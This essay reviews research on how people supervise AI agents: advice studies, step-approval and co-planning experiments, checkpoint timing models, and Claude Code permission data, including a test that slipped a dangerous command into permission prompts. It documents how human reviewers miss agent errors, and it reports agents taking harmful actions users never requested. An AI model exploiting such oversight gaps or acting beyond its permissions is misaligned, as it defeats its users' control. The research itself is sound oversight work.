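People resist machines more in some tasks than in others. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, which compared tasks that people see as objective, based on measurable facts, with tasks they see as subjective, based on opinion or intuition. In one experiment, the researchers ran online advertisements for advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of viewers clicked on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithm version, which the researchers treat as equal. For dating advice, 2.1% clicked on the human version and 0.5% on the algorithm version.

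Money and romance differ in many ways, so another experiment kept the task the same and changed only its description. Participants could rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Reliance was 0.41 on the researchers' scale among those who read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and 0.22 among those who read that feelings and intuition drive them. The difference almost disappeared, at 0.40 and 0.36, among people who had read that algorithms can create music and understand emotions. Describing dating as a matter of quantifiable data similarly drew more clicks to the advertisement for the algorithm, according to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*.

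These results are mostly about what people think machines can do. Castelo and colleagues argue that consumers expect algorithms to be bad at tasks that people approach with emotion or intuition. That belief was common in 2019, but people who have since had a language model write a tactful email have some reason to doubt it. This part of the effect has probably weakened and should weaken further as AI improves.

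The experiments provide less evidence about choices that depend on personal taste, such as picking a hotel. People may want to make these choices themselves even if they don't doubt an agent's abilities.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Some experiments have found the opposite of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise their estimate. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far participants moved from their first answer towards the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely.

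| What people estimated | Advice labelled as an algorithm's | Same advice labelled as people's |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The chart position of pop songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How a stranger would rate a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

By these averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then received advice of 163 would give a final answer of 152 if she thought the advice came from an algorithm, and 149 if she thought it came from people. When other participants could choose their adviser for the weight task, 75% picked the algorithm over another participant. *People may trust computers more than advice from humans*, from the Terry College of Business, describes a study in which 1,500 people judged photographs and relied more on algorithms as the task got harder.

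The results about dating seem to conflict, but the experiments put people in different positions. People clicking on a dating advertisement were presumably looking for a partner for themselves, while Logg's participants were guessing what a fictional Julia or Mike would think, which had no consequences for their own lives. An office worker might likewise let an agent choose a hotel for a visiting speaker but want to choose the hotel for her own trips. The human alternative also differed, since one experiment offered a human adviser and the other offered the average guess of 48 strangers.

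People may also prefer an algorithm's advice and still want control, because everyone in the advice experiments gave the final answer themselves. On average they moved less than halfway towards the algorithm's answer. Logg and colleagues report that the preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who make forecasts regularly. These professionals relied on the algorithm less than other people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experienced accountants or travel bookers may also trust their own judgement too much, though an accountant usually knows far more about her task than someone making an estimate from a photograph.

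### From forecasts to office agents

Wheeler and colleagues point out that handing a whole task to an agent is different from taking advice. Participants in the forecasting experiments could adjust every number before it counted. The closest equivalents at work are an unsent draft and a shortlist from which nothing has been booked.

With that restriction, the adjustable-forecast result is the most likely to carry over. Dietvorst and colleagues also found it with a second forecasting task, and with both human and statistical forecasts, so it doesn't depend on what people thought of algorithms ten years ago. The accuracy finding carries over less well. A maths score has a correct value, and people's changes mostly moved the forecast away from it. But if the account manager replaces the agent's hotel with one she likes better, she may have improved the result by getting what she wanted.

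Whether people will avoid an agent after seeing it make mistakes is harder to predict. The model in those experiments was visibly wrong on nearly every forecast, but a good agent may file 50 receipts correctly before it gets one wrong. An employee might forgive that error or start checking everything.

Whose money is at stake probably matters a great deal. People in the quiz paid for control out of their own expected winnings, and most stopped when it became expensive. An employee who insists on choosing a flight may cost her employer $60 and herself nothing. The quiz results suggest that many people take control when it is free, so employees may keep more decisions than the laboratory figures imply, but this would not show that they value those decisions highly. A company could learn more about how much travellers value choosing by letting them keep part of the saving whenever they accept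 the agent's choice.

Having to answer for the result could make people want more control over a decision, or less. The bank staff who had to defend automated loan decisions wanted more influence over them. But Owens and colleagues also cite experiments in which people used an intermediary to shift the blame for a harmful decision. An employee might be glad to let an agent reject a colleague's expense claim so that she can say the system did it. Nobody in the quiz had to justify a bet to a manager, so its results can't show which tendency is stronger.

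Repetition may reduce the appeal of deciding. Participants made ten bets or twenty forecasts in a single session, and the task was new to them. Someone who has approved hundreds of taxi receipts may get no satisfaction from approving another, even if she once did.

Employers should be careful with the finding that two percentiles of control worked almost as well as ten, because it means people may accept a machine because they have a say, even if it changes almost nothing. A company could make its staff happier with an agent by letting them rewrite the greeting in each email it drafts, but this would not stop a wrong price in the email from reaching the customer.

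## Experiments with working agents: what human involvement improves and what it costs

Someone using an office agent can change its plan, correct it halfway, answer its questions or work on the same document, as well as adjust its final answer. Researchers have tested these arrangements with working agents since 2024, with mixed results. People improved the outcome when they had information the agent lacked, or when they could see that it was stuck. They were much worse at noticing mistakes in work that looked fine, and they sometimes spoiled work that was already right.

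### Editing the plan and approving the steps

He and colleagues tested two kinds of involvement separately. They recruited 248 people online and gave each of them six everyday tasks to do with an agent. The tasks were simulated, so no real payments were made, but people earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. For each task, the agent first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as searching for a flight or making a payment.

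About half the participants could edit the plan before the agent started, by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, which is a form of co-planning. The rest had to accept the plan. Whichever group they were in, about half could also check every action and approve it, ask for a different one or choose one themselves, which is a form of step approval. The others had to accept whatever the agent did. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

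The table gives the share of people in each group whose task ended with the correct result.

| Task | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making two currency exchanges | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Paying off a credit card | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Booking a television repair | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Setting alarms | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
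| Booking return flights | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The averages do not differ significantly, so the editing and checking produced no clear overall benefit. But results improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

Planning the trip to Japan benefited most from step approval. The agent's plan was good, but when it carried out the second step, it tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct its actions raised the success rate from 0.06 to 0.23, a significant gain, but more than three quarters of them still ended up with a wrong result.

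The currency task shows why it matters when people can check an agent's work. The task called for two exchanges, but the plan put both in one step, and the agent dropped one because it took only one action per step. People who could correct every action but not the plan never succeeded, because they couldn't add a step once the agent had started. Those who could edit the plan needed only to split the step in two, but roughly nine in ten of them still failed.

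On the alarm task, the original plan was perfect and the agent working alone was right 95% of the time. Letting people edit the plan significantly reduced that success rate. The flight task also started with a perfect plan, and the success rate was 98% with no human involvement and 90% to 92% with it. This difference was not significant, since the group with no involvement had one failure and the others had five or six each. Editing did significantly lower the quality of the flight plans, from 5.0 to an average of 4.6 or 4.8 on a five-point scale.

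Editing made the plan significantly worse in four of the six tasks and better in only one, the currency task. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 did so at least once. They deleted steps 394 times and added steps 183 times, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. He and colleagues don't identify which edits made the plans worse, but someone who deletes a tedious step may also delete a date or an account number that the agent needs.

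Involvement also made the tasks harder. On a standard workload questionnaire, people who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who checked each action reported more effort.

### Why plausible plans misled people

He and colleagues expected that people who worked on a plan would become better judges of it. They asked all participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one.

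All four groups scored 0.50 or 0.51. Three of the six original plans were perfect, so anyone who trusted every original plan without reading it would have scored 0.50. Many people seem to have done something close to this. On tasks that began with a perfect plan, 75% to 97% of people in each group had calibrated trust, compared with only 3% to 27% on tasks that began with a flawed plan. People who checked every action were also no better at judging the final result.

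The flawed plans were easy to believe because they were clearly and logically structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." A reader checking the plan against the currency request would have found both exchanges. The sentence describing them was fine as written and failed only because of how the software would process it. He and colleagues acknowledge that users could not easily tell how a step would become an action.

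People also had to judge the plan before seeing anything it produced. One participant wanted to test the plan, see what happened and then go back to planning, which the experiment didn't allow. About a third of the runs that followed a perfect plan still failed. In most of these, the agent filled in a wrong detail or could not produce a valid action.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old when the study appeared in 2025. A current agent would be very unlikely to miss one part of a two-part currency request, so the averages in the table are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The alarm and flight tasks are probably the most relevant now, because the agent already did them almost perfectly. With so few errors to correct, people had more chances to make the results worse than to improve them.

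The experiment had another limit that a better model wouldn't remove. Everyone received the same requests, and the researchers had set the correct answer to each one. Nobody was booking a flight for themselves, so involvement could not help anyone get an option that suited them better. Later experiments come closer to testing this benefit, though most used GPT-4o, which is much better than GPT-3.5 but well behind today's agents.

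### Planning a trip side by side

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a shared workspace where a person and an agent can edit the same document and message each other at any time. (Shao also led the WORKBank survey.) Ninety-nine people with relevant expertise or a practical need for the work completed 150 sessions with an agent running on GPT-4o: 50 planning a trip, 50 analysing a table of data, and 50 writing the "related work" section of a research paper.

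The researchers also gave each person's original request to an agent that worked alone, and the users compared the two results. They preferred the joint result 86% of the time for travel plans (95% confidence interval 76% to 96%), 74% for data analysis, and 66% for the related-work section.

This is a far larger benefit than He and colleagues found, and much of the difference is probably because these users had their own preferences, which the agent could ask about. The agent working alone had only the first request, so a user who had written a longer one might have been just as happy with its plan. People may also have favoured a plan because they had helped to make it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give both agents the same information and hide which plan was which.

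Average satisfaction with working together was 4.06 out of 5 for data analysis and 3.78 for travel, but only 3.06 for the related-work section. There, users had strong views on how to organise the papers and often had to instruct the agent step by step. In 65% of all sessions, the researchers found communication failures, such as an agent that gave no progress updates or summarised its actions badly.

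Every session with real people produced a finished result because the participants made sure of it. When a language model played the user, with a limit of 30 steps, the GPT-4o agent finished only 74% of its travel plans, compared with 87% when it worked alone. The plans it finished with the simulated user scored higher than those it finished alone, at 0.67 against 0.59. If unfinished plans count as zero, the agent did slightly better alone, at 0.52 against 0.49. By the same calculation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the simulated user, at 0.64 against 0.57. Whether collaboration helps can therefore depend on how well the agent handles conversation, as well as on what the user contributes.

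Shao and colleagues also had 20 professional travel planners compare the shared workspace with a version that used the same agent but made the person and the agent take turns. Satisfaction was higher without turns, at 3.95 against 3.55, and 70% preferred that version. Part of the appeal of shared editing seems to be that people can step in at any moment.

Shared control has also worked well for moving around websites. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CowPilot*, built a browser extension in which the agent highlights its next action for up to five seconds and then carries it out unless the user objects. Silence counts as consent, the opposite of step approval. The researchers tested it on 27 web tasks:

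| Who did the task | Success rate | Steps the person took, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o agent alone | 48% | 0 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 |
| Person and GPT-4o agent | 95% | 1.1 |
| Small Llama agent alone | 4% | 0 |
| Person and small Llama agent | 81% | 4.2 |

Human help greatly improved the GPT-4o agent's results, but the helpers were three of the researchers who wrote the paper. They knew the system's weaknesses, and an ordinary employee would probably notice fewer problems. Together, a person and the agent completed only one or two more of the 27 tasks than a person working alone. The step count also understates the human effort, because someone who has five seconds to object has to keep watching. With the small Llama model, people did worse than they did alone.

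An agent that shares a document also has to interpret the user's edits correctly. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2026) watched ten professional designers work on the same canvas as an agent. The agent sometimes misread or reversed the designers' changes, which discouraged them from intervening again. The researchers then built an agent that tracks each change and decides whether to revise its plan or leave the designer's work alone.

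Twelve designers used the second agent over two days and worked alongside it in 34% of 255 turns. While watching it, they discovered preferences they hadn't considered and expressed them by editing the design. This fits the theory that people construct some preferences as they choose. But Son and colleagues did not compare this arrangement with another, so their study can't show whether it improved the designs.

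### Letting the agent ask

An agent can also take the lead and ask the person only for what it lacks. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that calls on a person much as it would call on a search tool, when it needs a preference, private knowledge or permission to decide. The day before the test, participants filled in a questionnaire about their abilities, their knowledge and their limits on what the agent could do without them.

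Sixteen people then each planned two trips, one with this agent and one through an ordinary chat, in which they led the work and had the AI use its tools. They had 15 minutes for each trip. Both systems ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers varied the order. A program scored the plans on constraints such as staying within budget, using valid flight numbers and not eating at the same restaurant twice.

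When the agent led, the average score rose from 72.7 to 86.7 out of 100, and the usability score rose from 58 to 71. Mental effort on the travel task was lower, but not significantly. It fell significantly for another 16 people, who used the two systems to write stories.

These results are a good argument against making people manage every detail. One participant complained of the "management burden" of the ordinary chat. But the results don't show that the agent's questions improved the travel plans. The agent also split the task into parts and kept track of the constraints, which alone may have raised the score. To isolate the effect of the questions, Tang and colleagues would have needed a version that led the work without asking any. Some participants also felt "carried along" by the guidance, and the researchers suggest adding light checkpoints to make the user's control clearer.

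Mozannar and colleagues compared an agent that could ask for help with one that could not, but the user was simulated. They gave the Magentic-UI prototype 162 general questions that required work such as browsing the web and reading files. Alone, it answered 30.3% correctly. When a second language model played a user who had seen a human-written plan for answering each question, the success rate rose to 51.9%. The agent asked this user for help in only 10% of the tasks.

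Much of this gain could have come from the simulated user supplying the final answer whenever the agent failed to give one, which happened in 18% of tasks. The simulated user also had a worked solution, which few employees have when an agent gets stuck. When the simulated user had no worked solution but ran on a stronger model than the agent, the success rate was 42.6%.

In a separate study with 12 real people, several participants wanted Magentic-UI to ask more questions when a request was vague. For restaurant recommendations, one wanted it to ask about the budget and whether they were vegan. Two preferred several questions at once over one at a time. Nobody measured whether the extra questions would have improved their results.

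### How often an agent should stop

Asking questions helps an agent understand a request, but people may also want to check its work along the way. Zhou and colleagues studied how to time these checks to save time. They first watched eight people use commercial agents. The participants usually looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point. A late check can therefore waste a lot of work, but frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong.

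Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the agent will stop next at step *j*. The model estimates the time needed to finish the task as

**T(i, j) = C + P·V(j) + Σ Pₘ·(Dₘ + Fₘ + Rₘ + V(m − 1))**

where

- **C** is the time the user needs to confirm the work at step *j*
- **P** is the chance that the agent got every step since *i* right
- **Pₘ** is the chance that its first mistake was at step *m*, and the sum covers every step from *i* + 1 to *j*
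- **Dₘ**, **Fₘ** and **Rₘ** are the times needed to find that mistake, explain the correction and redo the work
- **V(k)** is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has confirmed step *k*.

A program works backwards from the last step to find the stops that minimize the total time. In one example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85% to 90% chance on each of the other three. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the best stops are steps 2, 3 and 5, so the checks are closer together where mistakes are more likely.

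The researchers tested the model with 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent that made planned mistakes. Participants supervised the agent while it filled a shopping basket, edited images and played a cooking game. They supervised each kind of task once with the stops the model had chosen and once with a single check at the end.

The extra stops cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. Most also disagreed that the stops had disrupted their work. But the effect on time depended heavily on where the mistake was. Tasks took about 29% less time when it came early, 2% less when it came in the middle, and 4.5% more when it came late.

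Every pair of trials in this comparison contained a mistake. Extra stops can only add time when an agent makes no mistakes, so the 13.5% time saving would shrink with a reliable agent and could become a loss. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task without a mistake only 35% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that rises to 95%, and under the model there would be little reason to stop before the end. An early check may still be worth keeping to catch misunderstandings about the request.

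Time is also the only cost in the model. For high-stakes actions, Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks no matter how accurate the agent is, but their experiment didn't include any.

Participants in the Magentic-UI study also cared about an action's possible consequences. Several wanted to approve payments, and individual participants mentioned sending emails and taking out subscriptions. Six of the 12 thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, though two others preferred more approvals than were strictly needed. Three found it excessive to be asked to approve a new plan when they had just requested the change themselves. Four wanted an option besides yes and no that let them tell the agent what to do instead.

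### What people miss when they check

A checkpoint prevents a mistake only if the person recognises it. Zhou and colleagues assume in their model that users always do, but in their first study people failed to identify the mistake in 5 of 40 trials. In two of these, the agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and it wasn't obvious whether that counted as a mistake.

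Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with Magentic-UI in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They first had 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise three tasks at once; participants could use any of the prototype's forms of supervision. These appear to be the same sessions that Mozannar and colleagues described, since the tasks and many of the quotations match.

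Among the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass were wrong. In the wrong pizza order, the agent's log listed three items but the basket held only two, and the user believed the log. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

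The same system received a good usability score of 74.6 out of 100. People can evidently find an agent easy to use while accepting wrong answers from it, so a company would learn little from a satisfaction survey about whether its employees are catching mistakes. Only 5 of the 12 participants said they would like to use the system frequently, though this may be due more to slow responses and a limited need for web agents than to concern about errors.

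In the second study, the researchers showed 12 people the finished work in three forms: a flowchart summarising the agent's process, a text with citations linking each claim to a screenshot, and a specification listing the requirements the agent had to meet and the assumptions it had made.

| Form | Wrong answers people judged correctly | Right answers people judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
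| Text with citations | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

Each form came with different tasks, so the order could partly reflect harder questions, and each percentage for the wrong answers covers only about two dozen judgements. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. As with the plans in the experiment by He and colleagues, a sensible-looking method made the result more believable even when the agent had carried it out badly.

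These figures are also rough estimates of *d*, the chance that a person catches a mistake when the agent stops. The invented example of paying for a flight assumed a *d* of 0.6, which now looks fairly optimistic. Participants here knew they were supposed to check the answer, and two thirds of the answers they saw were wrong. An employee who has seen 50 correct bookings in a row has less reason to look closely.

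The final study gave another 12 people an improved display based on the specification. They found mistakes moderately faster than with the old display (Hedges' *g* = −0.65, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores). Accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18), but when people missed a mistake, they were considerably more confident in their wrong answer (*g* = 0.85). People in SAP's choice experiment strongly preferred screens with more information about the agent's work. The study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is a reason for caution, because such information can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

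Watching the agent live also causes problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a 2025 paper on websites designed to manipulate users, participants had to follow both the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen. They focused on interpreting the agent and paid less attention to the website, so they could miss manipulative designs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an approver has to remember the goal, follow the plan, compare several sources and judge each request like an expert. Few people can do all that while doing their own work.

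Software may help by picking out the choices that deserve attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring programs can find important decisions that an agent has not reported, along with the evidence a user would need to check them. The guessed youth price is one such decision, and a traveller could check a sentence about it much more easily than a log of 40 clicks.

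### The designs compared

The table shows the main results for each design. The figures for co-planning and step approval come from He and colleagues, those for planned stops from Zhou and colleagues, those for agent questions from Tang and colleagues, and those for shared editing from *Collaborative Gym* and *CowPilot*. The one figure on future use comes from the Magentic-UI study. "No study" means that none of these experiments provides a result for that cell.

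| Design | Accuracy | Effort | Trust | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-planning | No overall gain; repaired one flawed plan but damaged good ones | More mental demand, time pressure and frustration | No better calibrated; less confidence in the plan | No study of co-planning alone; 5 of 12 would often use a system that included it |
| Step approval | No overall gain; trip planning rose from 0.06 to 0.23 | More effort | No better calibrated; less confidence in the result | No study |
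| A few planned stops | No study | 13.5% less time than one check at the end, when there was a mistake | No study | No study of later use; 81% preferred it to one check at the end |
| Final approval before a commitment | No study | No study | No study | No study |
| Agent questions | Travel score rose from 72.7 to 86.7, compared with a chat the user led | No significant change for travel; less mental effort for stories | No study | No study |
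| Shared editing | Users preferred the joint travel plan 86% of the time; web tasks rose from 48% to 95% | Far fewer steps than doing web tasks by hand; mental effort not measured | No study | No study; satisfaction with travel planning was 3.78 out of 5 |

The rows can't be ranked because the experiments used different tasks, models and comparisons. Shared editing has the most impressive numbers, but it was compared with an agent working alone, often without information that the user had. Agent questions did better than a chat that the user had to manage, which is easier to beat than a capable agent that works alone. He and colleagues set the hardest test for human involvement, since their participants had no preferences to add and many of the plans were already perfect.

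If an agent doesn't know what the traveller wants, a few questions at the start or a shared draft should help more than a series of approvals. If it is likely to misunderstand a long task, an early stop can save time. Approving each step is hard to recommend for routine work. It helped with one task out of six when the agent was weak, and with a stronger agent, people would spend the same effort to catch fewer errors.

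None of the designs has yet made people reliably better at telling good work from bad. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of ways to supervise agents that use a computer, in which the method had more effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on whether they could correct them. A company may therefore reduce harm more by limiting what its agents can do than by asking employees to check the work more carefully.

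The evidence on future use is especially thin. An opinion given after an hour with a prototype can't show whether people would keep using it, and even the designers in the study by Son and colleagues had only two days. Someone who enjoys planning a trip with an agent once may not want to answer the same questions every week.

The empty row for final approval is the most surprising gap, because people in interviews and surveys describe this checkpoint more clearly than any other. Magentic-UI includes it, but Mozannar and colleagues didn't test it separately from the other features. A useful experiment would let travellers spend a real budget on their own trips. One group's agent would buy a ticket without asking, another's would ask for approval of a single flight, and a third's would offer a shortlist. Researchers could compare the number of wrong tickets in each group to see how many mistakes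 each kind of approval catches, and compare travellers' satisfaction to see whether the shortlist was worth the extra effort.

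## Agents in use: approvals, growing experience and adoption in companies

Usage records can show how people supervise an agent after months of practice, but the companies that keep these records also sell the agents, so they have an interest in the results. The most detailed records come from coding agents, which write, test and run software. As users of these agents gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more often. It is less clear whether people who use agents for email, travel or documents behave the same way.

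### From approving each action to stepping in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default at the time, users had to approve the agent's actions as it worked, a form of step approval. They could also turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

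Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than newer users, which suggests that they had not simply stopped paying attention. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. If turns were independent, the chance of at least one interruption in ten turns would be 61% at the higher rate and 40% at the lower one.

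Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise agents. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. For example, an account manager used to booking travel with an agent would no longer approve every click on the airline's site, but would stop the search if she noticed it was using the wrong airport.

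Some of the increase in interruptions may only reflect how Anthropic counts objections. A user who approves each action can object by refusing permission, but once she turns on auto-approval, she has to interrupt instead. Experienced users may therefore object no more often than beginners.

The averages also don't prove that the same people auto-approve and keep watch. Some experienced users might approve everything automatically and never watch, while others still approve by hand and interrupt often. Interruption rates for auto-approved sessions alone would test Anthropic's explanation better.

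Anthropic also used its model to sort the reasons why the agent stopped and why people interrupted it. The most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
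| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for login details or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent stopped about three times as often to offer a choice as to get approval, so many of its stops gave users a chance to get what they preferred as well as to catch errors. How often users interrupt the agent is a poor measure of how often they catch errors, because they also interrupt when it is slow or when they no longer need it.

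Users also often got involved because the agent asked them to. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

### Other explanations for the trend

Anthropic's figures compare newer users with more experienced ones and don't follow the same people over time. Suppose 100 people start using an agent and 20 of them auto-approve. If 50 of the others stop using it, the share who auto-approve rises to 40% without anyone changing their habits. The most experienced users in Anthropic's data were also unusually heavy users. The auto-approval data covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the results were published five months later, so reaching 750 sessions took about five sessions a day, including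 weekends.

Default settings are another possible explanation, which Anthropic also mentions. Auto-approval was off by default, and some users may have wanted it from the start but taken a while to find it.

The agent was also improving, so a person's 750th session often used a better model than their tenth. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Someone could reasonably give a better agent more freedom without changing their general attitude to agents.

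Against this, Anthropic points out that the length exceeded by one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose steadily through new model releases, which suggests that model ability wasn't the only cause. But the median turn stayed around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic studied nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and saw some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise long tasks less closely even when they want more control.

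Outside researchers have begun to collect their own records. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues (2026) logged the sessions of open-source developers who opted in. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined an early version of that collection with other public logs, totaling 20,574 sessions. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's usage data, reports that users often correct coding agents in the SWE-chat records. This supports the idea that people keep intervening, though developers who publish their sessions may be more careful than most.

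Software is also easier to supervise than much other office work, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while an account manager can't test an apology to a customer before sending it. Anthropic notes that people may be slower to move away from approving each step where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

People often cite two figures from Anthropic as evidence that users approve agents' requests without reading them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, while *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, so it isn't good evidence that users became more careless.

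A high approval rate is what one would expect from careful users if nearly all requests are harmless, and Anthropic says most of them probably are. The approval rate can be written as

**A = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − d)**

where

- **b** is the share of requests that people ought to refuse
- **f** is the chance that they refuse a harmless request
- **d** is the chance that they catch a bad one.

People could become far less attentive to bad requests with almost no effect on the approval rate. In an invented example, 0.5% of requests are bad and people refuse 2.6% of the harmless ones. They approve 97.0% of all requests if they catch nine in ten of the bad ones, and 97.4% if they catch only one in ten.

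Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the response to Claude Code's plans. Users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval, so they clearly don't accept whatever appears on the screen out of habit. But a plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If a plan contained 16 decisions and users had a 3% chance of objecting to each, they would reject 39% of plans while being no more attentive than they were to single requests.

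It is also easier to have an opinion about a plan than about a single command. A programmer may want a different approach even when the proposed one would work, but she rarely has a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder. The high rejection rate is a good reason to show people plans, but it doesn't prove that they reject the right ones. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who edited plans made good ones worse.

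Many people have set up their agents to ask for approval less often. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. These choices show more clearly than the approval rate that people find approving each step tiresome. They aren't always careless, because pre-approving a harmless command sets a sensible limit.

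But many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says 43% had rules allowing the agent to run programs in languages such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A user who meant to approve a routine tool may have given the agent much more control than she realised.

### A dangerous request among routine ones

Better evidence about attention comes from a test in which the researchers knew which request was bad. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm.

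Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits approval fatigue. But about five in six testers did not refuse the command even early on, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall rate. Perhaps they didn't understand the command, or didn't care much about a test environment that contained none of their own work.

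Part of the decline from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between the testers rather than fatigue. People who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the later group may have contained more careless testers from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it timed the dangerous request at random. If the timing was random and everyone saw a similar number of requests, the decline would be strong evidence that repeated requests make people less attentive.

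If the traveller in the invented flight example caught 13.6% of errors, the value of asking her approval to catch them would fall from $9 to about $2, less than the $3 cost of interrupting her. Asking would still be worthwhile, but only because she might prefer another flight. A traveller paying for her own trip would probably catch more than 13.6% of errors, since a wrong date is easier to recognise than a dangerous command and she has more reason to care.

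Anthropic used the test to argue for auto mode, in which a separate AI checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. This check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers had seen. The company also found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in real sessions flagged by its safety systems. They appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

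The controlled test is fairly convincing evidence that an automatic check can spot obvious danger better than tired or uninterested reviewers. The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task. Neither shows that people should stop reviewing altogether. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that its automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. It said that replacing careful manual approval with the check was "arguably a regression". The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

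An automatic check also can't account for preferences the user has never expressed. For office work, it therefore seems best to have automatic checks replace routine approvals, while people still make the choices that depend on what they want.

Some vendors already advise users to sort permissions this way. Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the documentation for its office agent Work, suggests allowing frequently used read-only functions and keeping manual approval for functions that change things, especially deletions and broad edits, until the user is confident.

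The new default in Claude Code will make usage figures harder to interpret. Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026 unless users had chosen another default. In October, it said it would extend the change to most Claude apps on those plans. People who ran the agent without approvals before August had usually decided to do so, but those who do so now may never have opened the settings.

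### Office and browser agents

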